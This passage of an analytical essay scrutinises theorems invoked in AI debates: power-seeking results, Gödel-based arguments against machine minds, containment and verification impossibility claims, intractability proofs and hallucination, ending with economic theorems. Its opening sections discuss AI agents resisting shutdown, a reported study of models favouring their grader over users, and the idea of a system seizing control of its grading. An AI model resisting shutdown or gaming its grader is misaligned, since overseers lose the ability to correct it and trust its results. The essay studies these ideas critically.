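The natural reply is that people who can switch a system off threaten almost any goal it has. Turner and colleagues wrote that agents which maximize average reward would generally stop us from deactivating them if they could. Thorstad grants that this would be enough if such agents saw the complete disempowerment of humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. But there may be easier ways to avoid shutdown, such as being useful, and disempowering people could also close off options. According to Thorstad, Gallow also makes this last point,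 on the grounds that there would be fewer agents left to interact with.

People don't always have to compete for power in the formal sense. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza, all so meek that if anyone suggested a topping, the others would go along with it. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, one agent's power to get its way generally depends on the others' inability to stop it. Tarsney leaves it to future work to identify when seeking power would mean disempowering others.

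His results are most worrying for a system that has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That chance would appeal to almost any expected utility maximizer, unless its prospects were already very good or seeking power had very large downsides. In a world with many powerful agents that limit one another, the results may predict little. So part of the disagreement is about how far ahead of everyone else the first such system will be, which a theorem about preferences can't settle.

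### Reward and the goals of trained systems

All of this assumes that a system has goals and pursues them well. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, told Turner early on that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. An evolutionarily optimal human would be born knowing an enormous amount, but we can't infer anything from that about how people actually behave. A neural network that starts from random settings and trains on a random reward function would probably get stuck early and never learn to think in terms of goals.

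Turner defended his approach at the time as a simplified model that later work could make more realistic. He later wrote that Ngo had been "very right", and that not listening had made his own work much less useful.

In May 2023, Turner called one of his posts on the theorems "practically irrelevant to alignment", mainly because of how it treated reward. The post treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In real training, reward usually serves to adjust the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The resulting system may pursue something that merely accompanied the reward, like the *CoinRun* agent that ignored the coin. It might also pursue reward itself, but training with reward doesn't guarantee this.

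Even so, he called the post "beautiful" in the same note. He has said he is still proud of the 2021 paper, and that the 2022 paper on retargetable agents has a better chance of applying to real systems. He also thinks the theorems may still be informative about a system that contains something like a utility function and uses it to choose between plans. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such systems.

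Researchers at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research have since tested whether training can make a system seek reward (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers favored another. The later versions acted more in line with what the grader favored.

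In that run, reinforcement learning moved the model towards pursuing its reward, a picture Turner had called unrealistic. This doesn't make the model's behaviour optimal or revive the argument from counting goals. If Højmark and colleagues have found a general tendency, advanced systems may share the fairly specific goal of doing whatever earns a high grade. To predict whether such a system would seek power, researchers would need to work out what that goal favours, for instance whether the system could get better grades by taking control of the grading. They couldn't work this out from the proportion of relabelled goals that favour keeping options open.

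## Gödel's theorems and arguments against machine minds

Like the arguments from the power-seeking theorems, an older argument that no machine could be a mind depends on an unproved claim. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about the limits of formal proof. Lucas (1961) wrote in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that Gödel's theorem seemed to him to prove that minds cannot be explained as machines. The physicist Roger Penrose has defended similar arguments since 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if Lucas and Penrose are right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle.

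Gödel's theorems are correct, but the conclusion that human minds are not machines also requires people to know that the system said to model their reasoning is consistent. Neither theorem shows that they can know this.

### The two theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A computer must be able to check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. (This has nothing to do with complete preferences.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the theorems in roughly this form:

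- First theorem: any consistent formal system that includes a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete.
- Second theorem: no such system can prove its own consistency.

The first theorem needs only a few basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers, and the second needs slightly more. Gödel's original proof of the first assumed a little more than consistency, but J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.

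The first theorem fails if any of its conditions is dropped. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it is complete. Taking every truth about whole numbers as an axiom would give a consistent and complete system, but no computer could tell in general whether a statement was an axiom. A system for whole numbers with addition but no multiplication can also be complete.

To prove the first theorem, Gödel gave every statement and proof a code number. "This is a proof of that statement" then becomes a claim about two numbers, which the system can check by calculation. He used the codes to construct a sentence G that the system proves to be equivalent to "no number is the code of a proof of G". People often paraphrase G as "this sentence is unprovable", although strictly it is a statement about numbers.

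If the system proved G, some number would be the code of that proof, and the system could verify this by calculation. It would then also prove that G has a proof, which is equivalent to the negation of G, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove G, so no number is the code of a proof of G, and G is true.

"Unprovable" here means unprovable in this particular system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misunderstanding that the theorem shows there are truths nobody can prove. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, can't prove its own consistency. But a stronger system that also deals with sets of whole numbers can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and a still stronger system can prove that the second system is consistent.

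### Lucas's argument

Lucas's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, because it has a limited number of starting assumptions and kinds of operation.
2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true.
3. A person can see that this sentence is true.
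4. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, or even add a rule that generates such sentences forever. But the improved machine would have a new Gödel sentence. Lucas compares the argument to a game in which the mechanist, who believes the mind is a machine, has to go first. The mechanist specifies a machine, and Lucas points to a sentence it can't produce.

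Premise 2 applies the first theorem, but premise 3 goes beyond it. The proof shows that G is true *if the system is consistent*. The system can prove this conditional too, because the reasoning is simple enough to carry out as arithmetic on code numbers. It first proves "if this system is consistent, then G is unprovable", and from that, "if this system is consistent, then G". (The second theorem follows, because a system that could prove its own consistency could also prove G, which no consistent system can do.) A person who knows only the conditional therefore has no advantage over the machine.

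To see that G is true, the person has to know that the system is consistent. *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, a 1995 review of Penrose's work by the logician Solomon Feferman, explains that Peano arithmetic proves that G is true if and only if the system is consistent. So seeing that G is true is no easier than seeing that the system is consistent.

People can recognize some truths that a given formal system can't prove. For example, most mathematicians would say they know that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because its axioms are plainly true of the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can't prove this, but knowing it shows only that a person's reasoning goes beyond Peano arithmetic. Lucas needs to show that a person's reasoning also goes beyond whatever system is supposed to match all of their mathematical reasoning.

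It can be extremely hard to tell whether a system is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, considers Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, added as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no whole number has a certain checkable property. If the hypothesis were false, some number would have that property and Peano arithmetic could prove that it does, so the enlarged system would contain a contradiction. If the hypothesis is true, the enlarged system is consistent. In 2018 nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody could say whether the system's Gödel sentence was true.

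In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Results like this neither refute nor confirm Lucas's argument, because he allowed that machines might outdo people in nearly all of arithmetic. A machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis still has a Gödel sentence if it is consistent, and the proof doesn't show whether a person could know that sentence to be true.

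Koellner's construction works for the Riemann hypothesis and for any other claim that can be stated as "no whole number has this checkable property." Someone who could always tell whether a system was consistent could therefore settle every such claim, which no machine can do. An argument against machine minds that starts by assuming people have this ability is assuming its conclusion.

### Objections and replies

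Turing (1950) answered an argument of this kind eleven years before Lucas published his. He started from his own related result about questions that computers can't answer. People now cite results of this kind in arguments about AI safety too. Turing agreed that every particular machine has limits, but said that people had merely asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has none. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that a person who outdoes one machine hasn't shown that they can outdo all machines at once.

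Lucas replied to the last point that he doesn't need to beat every machine at once. The mechanist claims that some single machine matches the mind, so Lucas only needs to find a fault in whichever one the mechanist picks. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't supply the proof that Turing said was missing.

In 1960, the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. He argued that a person can prove only that if the machine is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and that the machine can prove this too. Lucas conceded that there is "no absolute proof" that a machine is consistent, and that at best we can say it is consistent if we are.

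Putnam also suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence, so the argument wouldn't apply to it. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions. He said that people don't accept every statement, and that when they find a contradiction they try to get rid of it.

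This shows that people try to be consistent, but not that they succeed. Lucas mentions that the intuitive theory of sets had seemed obvious but turned out to contain a contradiction. He says that if arithmetic also turned out to contain one, we would revise it. But we can be willing to correct errors without knowing that none remain.

Lucas also argued that a mind can reasonably assert its own consistency, because the second theorem rules out a formal proof within the system but not an informal argument from outside it. This may be right for a mind that isn't a machine. But if a mind were a machine, and its informal arguments led it to produce the statement of its own consistency as a truth of arithmetic, the second theorem implies that it would be inconsistent. So we can't rely on such arguments without first assuming that the mind isn't a machine.

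Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge* quotes a 1996 talk in which Lucas shifted the burden to the mechanist by asking the mechanist to vouch that the proposed model of the mind is consistent. If the mechanist can't, the model isn't plausible. If the mechanist can, we know that the model's Gödel sentence is true, though the model can't produce it.

However, a model could be consistent and match a mind exactly without anyone being able to confirm it. Paul Benacerraf had raised this possibility in a 1967 reply to Lucas's original paper, arguing that a person might be a machine but be unable to know which one.

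### Penrose's versions

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He argued that mathematicians accept a proof because they can break it down into steps they see to be correct, not because they trust obscure rules. If an algorithm produced all their judgments, they should therefore be able to recognize that it was sound, or led only to truths, and then see that its Gödel sentence was also true. But even if mathematicians can check each step of every proof, the algorithm that finds and judges those steps might be far too complicated for anyone to check.

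In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose concluded that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" to establish mathematical truth. Koellner points out that this can be proved, given suitable assumptions about what people can know. But it rules out only algorithms that mathematicians can know to be sound. They could still be using an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that they can't know to be sound.

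Penrose (1996), replying to his critics, accepted that these are logical possibilities but doubted that they are plausible, partly because our remote ancestors had no use for advanced mathematics. It would therefore be surprising if natural selection had given them an algorithm that could handle it. He thinks selection is more likely to have favoured a general ability to understand, which he takes to be non-computational. But it could equally have favoured a general ability that is computational, so the argument doesn't show that the mind goes beyond computation.

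Penrose also considered robots that learn mathematics through neural networks or simulated evolution. He argued that even if nobody could understand the resulting programs, people could know the procedures that produced them and use these to construct a formal system for what the robots prove. We would then know what the system is, but not that it is sound. Engineers may have every number inside a trained neural network and still not know whether it will ever output a false statement. Penrose replies that the robots would have to trust their own methods, but this again relies on the assumption that a reasoner can know that it is sound.

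Penrose said that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they can in principle come to see. He warned that science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. But we can reject his premise and still trust the mathematics that science uses, because that trust doesn't require certainty about every principle that an ideal mathematician might ever accept.

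In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose also gave a new argument, meant to avoid the problem of knowing which machine one is. His 1996 reply sets it out roughly as follows. Suppose that a system F captures every method of proof available to people, and call this supposition "I am F".

1. My methods of proof are sound, so if I am F, then F is sound.
2. Adding the true statement "I am F" to F gives a larger system, F′, which is sound too.
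3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ can't prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that this sentence is true if I am F. F′ contains all my methods and the statement "I am F", so it should be able to prove the sentence.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

The argument asks me to suppose that I am F and see what follows. I don't need to know that I am F, but I do need to know that my own methods are sound. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) thinks the contradiction comes from this assumption about soundness. A reasoner with unrestricted beliefs about its own soundness can run into a contradiction even if it isn't a machine, so the contradiction doesn't show that we aren't machines.

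Penrose replied that the problem disappears if the argument considers only statements of the form "this particular computation never ends". The statement that all of someone's beliefs of this kind are true is not itself of this kind, so that person can trust those beliefs without paradox. Shapiro argues in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument* that Penrose seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which make the premises inconsistent. According to Shapiro, the usual restrictions on these notions either invalidate the reasoning or bring in further assumptions.

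Feferman found several technical mistakes in *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose had written, for example, that adding a system's Gödel sentence to its axioms can't make a consistent system inconsistent. Feferman's counterexample is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is this system, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. But adding the system's Gödel sentence lets the system prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts the extra axiom.

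Penrose accepted Feferman's corrections, and both men thought the corrections left Penrose's main argument unaffected. Feferman found computational models of the mind extremely implausible, but he said Penrose's argument did not strengthen that view.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole-number solutions to equations that no human proof could ever settle, or both. He called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact".

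Suppose that some machine can prove exactly what an idealized human mind can prove, and that the mind proves only truths. By the first theorem, there is a true statement that the machine can neither prove nor disprove. The mind can't either, because it proves the same things. So if the mind is a machine of this kind, there are mathematical truths that no human can prove.

Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but he didn't think he could prove it. He allowed that a single finite rule might produce every axiom that people would find evident. In that case, he said, we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct.

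Even the disjunction applies to people only with a further assumption, because it concerns an idealized mind that never makes a mathematical mistake and has no limits on its time or memory. The logician George Boolos, whom Feferman quotes, remarked that it is "certainly not obvious" what it means to say that a human mind is a finite machine.

Koellner examines these arguments in a formal system called EAT, which combines arithmetic with axioms about truth and about what an idealized mind can prove. The axioms include assumptions favorable to Lucas and Penrose. The mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including some with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. It also knows whatever follows from what it knows, knows only truths, and, when it knows something, knows that it knows it. In the table, "is a machine" means that some machine produces exactly the same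 mathematical statements as the mind.

| Claim | Status in EAT |
|---|---|
| Either the mind is not a machine, or some mathematical truths are beyond any human proof. | Provable |
| The mind is a machine. | Consistent with the axioms |
| The mind knows that it is some machine. | Consistent with the axioms |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows itself to be. | Refutable |

William Reinhardt proved all of these results except the third, which Timothy Carlson proved in 2000. The last two claims differ only in the order of "knows" and "there is". A hotel guest can know that the safe has a combination without knowing what it is. Koellner suggests that this distinction may have misled people who thought they had a proof that the mind isn't a machine.

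Because the second claim is consistent with the axioms, nobody can derive Lucas's conclusion from them. A defender would have to add assumptions, as Penrose's new argument does. That argument requires a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth, which EAT doesn't have, so Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, constructs a system that has one and proves the disjunction there too. According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), there is a consensus that the argument for the disjunction is definitive, but nobody has compelling evidence for or against either half.

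### The wider pattern

The Swedish logician Torkel Franzén collected many looser uses of the theorems in *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005). Some people cite Gödel to show that the Bible can't be both consistent and complete, but the Bible isn't a formal system with axioms and rules of inference, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Others cite him to argue that physicists can never find a theory of everything. Franzén replies that the theorem would at most show that such a theory can't settle some questions of arithmetic. It doesn't follow that the theory would leave out anything about the physical world.

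In these cases, "complete" and "system" have taken on their everyday meanings. Lucas and Penrose mostly used the technical terms correctly, but they also needed to prove that people can be certain of their own consistency, which Gödel's theorems don't show. Lucas discussed this missing premise at length in his first paper. People have nevertheless presented the argument as a consequence of Gödel's theorem for more than sixty years, and *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) repeats it in a critique of AI.

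## Theorems said to show that AI cannot be made safe or cannot be built

Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This result now appears in arguments that nobody can make advanced AI safe. It rules out a checker that works on all programs, but not a proof that one particular program is safe.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

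The halting problem is to find one procedure that can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Some cases are easy, such as a program that counts down from ten and then stops. A harder case is a program that searches for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n above 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and stops when it finds some. This program will run forever, but proving that means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

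An engineer who had such a procedure could use it to write a program called Contrary, which reads the text of any program and determines whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". If she gives Contrary its own text, the procedure's answer about Contrary is wrong either way, so no procedure is right about every program.

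A problem is undecidable if no single procedure gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case. One case on its own can't be undecidable in this sense. If the question is whether one particular program stops on one particular input, either a procedure that always answers "stops" or one that always answers "runs forever" is correct, though we may not know which.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to what programs compute. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. Doubling every number is an example. Rice proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has such a property.

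The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program P ever stops. One can write a new program that first runs P and then doubles whatever number the user typed in. The new program doubles the number only if P stops, so a procedure that could always tell whether a program doubles its input would solve the halting problem.

Someone can still prove that a particular program doubles numbers, perhaps by reading its only line. Engineers can also use only programs they know how to check. For example, if a programming language's only form of repetition is loops that run a number of times fixed in advance, every program in it stops. A checker that approves only programs without loops or other repetition will never approve one that runs forever, though it will reject many that would have stopped.

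### The containment theorem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs another program T in isolation and then does something harmful. HaltHarm does harm only if T stops, so a procedure that always recognized harm in advance would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

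To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program on any input, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. Their formal definition also requires the machine to be programmable, take in information about the outside world and act on that world, but not to be clever. An ordinary laptop connected to a door lock would qualify if it had unlimited memory.

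The result also depends on unlimited memory. A machine with finite memory has finitely many possible states, so one could in principle determine whether it halts for a fixed input by running it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever. This is impractical for a real computer, which has far too many states.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that engineers want to know about particular programs rather than about all possible programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

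Even HaltHarm is easy to judge as a whole. It is not safe on all inputs, because it does harm when given a program that stops at once. But no procedure can tell, for every program T, whether HaltHarm will do harm when given T.

Much therefore depends on the assumption that a superintelligent machine must be able to run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues defend it by arguing that machines meant to help with epidemics or climate change will use general-purpose programming languages and take the state of the world as input. But a program that only prints one line can also be written in a general-purpose language, and it can't run arbitrary programs. CSER replies that designers could in principle build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. It adds that a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but has reasons for choosing which ones to carry out.

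This reply is right about the logic, but it doesn't show that advanced AI will be predictable in practice. CSER regards the unintended consequences of complex programs as a great potential source of risk.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the busy beaver problem. The task is to find, among Turing machines (simple idealized computers) with a given number of internal states, the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, nobody had proved whether about 40 of the five-state machines ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, but the general problem is still undecidable.

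The paper's main corollary accurately states that no single algorithm can solve an arbitrary instance of the containment problem. The 2021 abstract makes a stronger claim, that the simulations strict containment requires are "theoretically (and practically) impossible". *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, had called them "theoretically (and practically) infeasible".

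The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, announced that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible", although a later paragraph correctly referred to a "single algorithm". IMDEA Networks, a co-author's institute, repeated the stronger sentence in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, and the news site IO+ used the headline *‘Superintelligent machines are uncontrollable’*. These summaries changed the claim that no procedure works for every machine into the claim that no procedure works for any superintelligent machine.

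*The verification gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Rice's theorem among the "foundational mathematical laws" that make both "universal verification" of AI safety and "absolute control" impossible. The theorem supports the claim about verification, if "universal" means that one procedure covers all programs, but it doesn't support the claim about control. Alfonseca and colleagues, and CSER, state the theorem as if it covered any property that some programs have and others lack. That is too broad, because having more than a hundred lines is such a property and can be checked by counting.

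### One error in a million

Other arguments concern checks that are possible in principle but might take too long. In a plain-language summary in *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) gives the example of checking that an AI makes less than one error in a million, and warns that for powerful AI the time required "could exceed the age of the universe".

The theorem behind this warning is about systems whose input is m bits (zeros or ones) and whose output is either safe or unsafe. Yao proves that checking whether such a system's error rate is below a threshold is coNP-complete if the threshold is less than 1 in 2ᵐ. In a coNP problem, a single counterexample shows that the answer is no, and it is quick to confirm once found. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest of these. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves every case of them quickly, but Yao's theorem doesn't prove this.

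Yao takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and constructs a system that is safe on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. The system is safe on every input if and only if the formula is always true, and deciding whether a given formula is always true is coNP-complete.

A system with m bits of input has 2ᵐ possible inputs. If it errs on just one, its error rate is 1 in 2ᵐ, so an error rate below that must be zero. The theorem is therefore about checking for perfect safety, and it covers a threshold of one in a million only for very small systems.

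| Bits of input | Possible inputs | Does the theorem cover a threshold of one in a million? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | Yes |
| 19 | 524,288 | Yes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | No |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ | No |

With 19 bits, a laptop could try every input. With many more bits, random tests give good evidence. A system with an error rate of one in a million or higher has less than a 5 percent chance of passing all of three million random tests. Such tests could still miss a rare input that leads to disaster, which matters if someone is looking for one. Guaranteeing that no such input exists can be very hard, and this is the part of the warning that the theorem supports.

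Yao also writes that a tolerance of one in a billion falls in the intractable range "for any sufficiently complex system". But the theorem's threshold shrinks as the input gets longer, so the theorem no longer covers that tolerance for inputs of 30 bits or more.

Yao responds to the objection that this is a worst-case result by arguing that capable AI systems will seek out edge cases. But the theorem is about the systems that are hardest to check, and a point about the worst inputs to a given system doesn't show that the systems people build are among them. Yao does describe how to construct a system with a cryptographic backdoor that would be hard to detect. That is a reason to worry about deliberate sabotage, but not evidence that ordinary training produces such systems.

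The same preprint compares finding a safe neural network to hitting a single atom from across the galaxy. It bases this on a theorem that the safe settings of a network's parameters have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume. The proof itself is faulty. It treats the network's safety margin as a continuous function of the parameters, which implies that if one setting has more than the required margin, all settings close enough to it do too, and together they take up some volume.

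Yao presents a numerical experiment as support, but 186 of its 50,000 random policies (0.372 percent) met the safety threshold. Although the experiment used simpler policies than the theorem does, finding 186 safe ones is little evidence that safe policies take up no volume. Yao reported that a check of the core theorems in Lean was in progress. Such a check should catch a faulty proof, but it wouldn't test the claim about one error in a million, which isn't part of any theorem.

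### Is interpretability research self-defeating?

A second preprint, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), lists research programmes that its results supposedly eliminate. One is interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Yao calls it "self-defeating" and cites a corollary that any system that can make universal approximators completely interpretable must itself be uninterpretable.

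A universal approximator is, roughly, a type of network that can match any continuous function as closely as one likes if it is large enough. The corollary concerns complete explanations of all such networks, which is a much more ambitious goal than working out how one network adds two numbers.

The proof has three steps. First, a system that could explain all these networks would have to be a universal approximator. Second, every useful universal approximator is full of "catastrophic failures", according to the preprint's main theorem. Third, these failures make the system uninterpretable. But the preprint gives no reason why failures would make a system uninterpretable. Even if they did, the system's explanations could still be correct, just as historians can explain the causes of a war although nobody can completely explain how their brains work.

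Yao's main theorem relies on the universal approximation theorem, which shows that suitable networks exist. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) point out in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that this doesn't show whether training will find them. Yao argues that because networks can approximate badly behaved functions, every useful network must behave badly. But the same type of network can also output zero for every input, so its ability to approximate such functions doesn't show that any particular network behaves badly.

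Yao adds that real tasks require badly behaved functions, and cites adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network gets them wrong. These are a real problem, but the evidence comes from experiments on particular networks and doesn't prove that every useful network must have such failures.

Yao also credits the mathematician Hassler Whitney with showing that almost every smooth function is dense with singularities. But Whitney's best-known theorem on the subject, from 1955, shows that the singularities of a typical smooth map from one plane to another lie along curves, so they are not dense in the plane.

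The word "catastrophic" also has an unusual meaning here. Many networks compute functions made of straight pieces, and Yao treats the boundaries between pieces as sites of catastrophe. For example, a single artificial neuron can compute the output of a heater that gives no heat above 20 degrees and, below that, gives heat in proportion to how far the room is below 20. This function has a "catastrophe" at 20 degrees because its slope changes there, although the heat doesn't jump and the room stays comfortable.

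For a network with two inputs, Yao calculates a maximum safe complexity of about 0.00003, where complexity is something like the number of neurons or parameters. By this standard, a single neuron is more than 30,000 times too complex. Yao concedes that neural networks are useful in practice and suggests that the catastrophes are often latent, but a simpler explanation is that most of the catastrophes do no harm.

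### Proofs that human-level AI is out of reach

Sceptics of AI have made similar claims about whether anyone can build human-level systems. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues write that they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". The Dutch-language trade publication Computable reported that there will never be enough computing power to create human-level AI through machine learning.

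Their theorem is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has examples of situations paired with what people did in them. She needs to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that responds as a person might noticeably more often than guessing would. The theorem is that no efficient method can do this. The proof is meant to show that such a method would also solve a problem already known to be hard, which is to tell from examples of inputs with yes-or-no outputs whether some short program predicts the outputs perfectly or none does much better than a coin toss.

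Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that one such proof uses "examples" in two different senses. The paper presenting the proof introduces the examples as human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that can learn from any examples that a computer can generate efficiently. These include the output of cryptographic functions, which is extremely hard to predict. Human behaviour has much more structure. For example, a chess player's moves follow the rules of chess.

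Guerzhoy notes that replacing human-like AI in the proof with recognizing the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, would not change the mathematics. Yet computers had learned to recognize those pictures by 2012. The argument would apply equally to telling dark pictures from bright ones.

He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because it belongs to a class that is hard in general. Some puzzles in that class are easy because each of their conditions involves only two variables. To show that learning human behaviour is intractable, one would have to define that behaviour precisely and show that learning it is one of the hard cases.

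Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that they made the engineer's task easier than the real one, so the real task must be at least as hard as their simplified version. Guerzhoy replies that they simplified the task in some ways but may have made it harder by requiring the engineer to learn from arbitrary examples. He doesn't claim to have shown that learning human-like behaviour is tractable, or that nobody can repair the proof.

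Landgrebe and Smith correctly identify the limits of the universal approximation theorem, but they also argue that human-level AI is "mathematically impossible". They say that the mind is a complex system that nobody can model adequately, and they base the formal part of their argument on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average over one long history equals its average over all possible histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5 percent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 percent.

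Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour isn't ergodic either, so an AI system in use will always meet situations that differ from its training data. They conclude that good results in training provide "no guarantee" of good results later. Even if that is true, the system could still succeed. The gamble they use as an example isn't ergodic, yet anyone who records enough rounds can learn its odds. They warn that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems, but then the impossibility must come from some further fact about those systems, beyond their being non-ergodic.

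### "Never" and "inevitable"

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein states what the "never" depends on. Suppose a language model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 for B, and 0.8 for "A or B". If it always outputs the likelier answer, it will deny A, deny B and affirm "A or B". The argument applies mainly to questions asked in separate conversations. It also assumes that the model's probabilities for words reflect what the words mean, and Goldstein says that the result becomes a conditional for readers who reject that assumption.

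The title claim of *Hallucination is Inevitable*, a 2024 paper by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, depends on how the paper defines hallucination. In everyday use, a language model hallucinates when it makes up something false and presents it as fact, but Xu and colleagues count any output that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination. They take a list of models that a computer could generate, then construct a set of questions and choose the correct answers so that every model fails. The correct answer to the first question is something the first model doesn't output, the correct answer to the second is something neither of the first two models outputs, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets infinitely many questions wrong.

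This definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, unless that happens to be the correct answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe a model that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would be of little use as a general assistant, but it would never make anything up. They do prove that, under certain conditions, models trained only to predict text will make some false statements. But they say hallucinations persist after further training largely because tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty and so reward guessing.

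## The Coase, Modigliani–Miller and welfare theorems in economics

Most theorems about AI are too recent for anyone to know how long overstated summaries of them will last, but economics has older cases. The Coase theorem was reduced to the slogan that it doesn't matter who has the right to pollute, and the Modigliani–Miller theorem to the slogan that it doesn't matter how a firm raises its money. The welfare theorems were treated as proof that Adam Smith was right about markets. The theorems are correct, but each of these summaries leaves out conditions that seldom hold, and economists have only partly corrected them.

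### A factory and a laundry

Suppose smoke from a factory does $500 of damage a week to a nearby laundry's washing. The factory could stop the smoke by running a filter for $300 a week. The filter costs less than the damage it prevents, so using it is the efficient outcome.

If the laundry has a legal right to clean air, the factory must either run the filter or buy the laundry's permission to emit smoke. The filter costs $300 a week, and the laundry won't sell permission for less than the $500 a week it would lose from the smoke, so the factory runs the filter. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, the laundry can offer it $400 a week to run the filter, and each gains $100 a week from the deal. The factory runs the filter in both cases, but the laundry is $400 a week better off if it holds the right.

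Now suppose that negotiating a deal and checking that both sides keep to it costs $250 a week. The deal is worth only $200 to the two firms together, so they don't make it. The factory keeps emitting smoke if it holds the right, but if the laundry holds the right, the factory runs the filter as before, because that doesn't require a deal.

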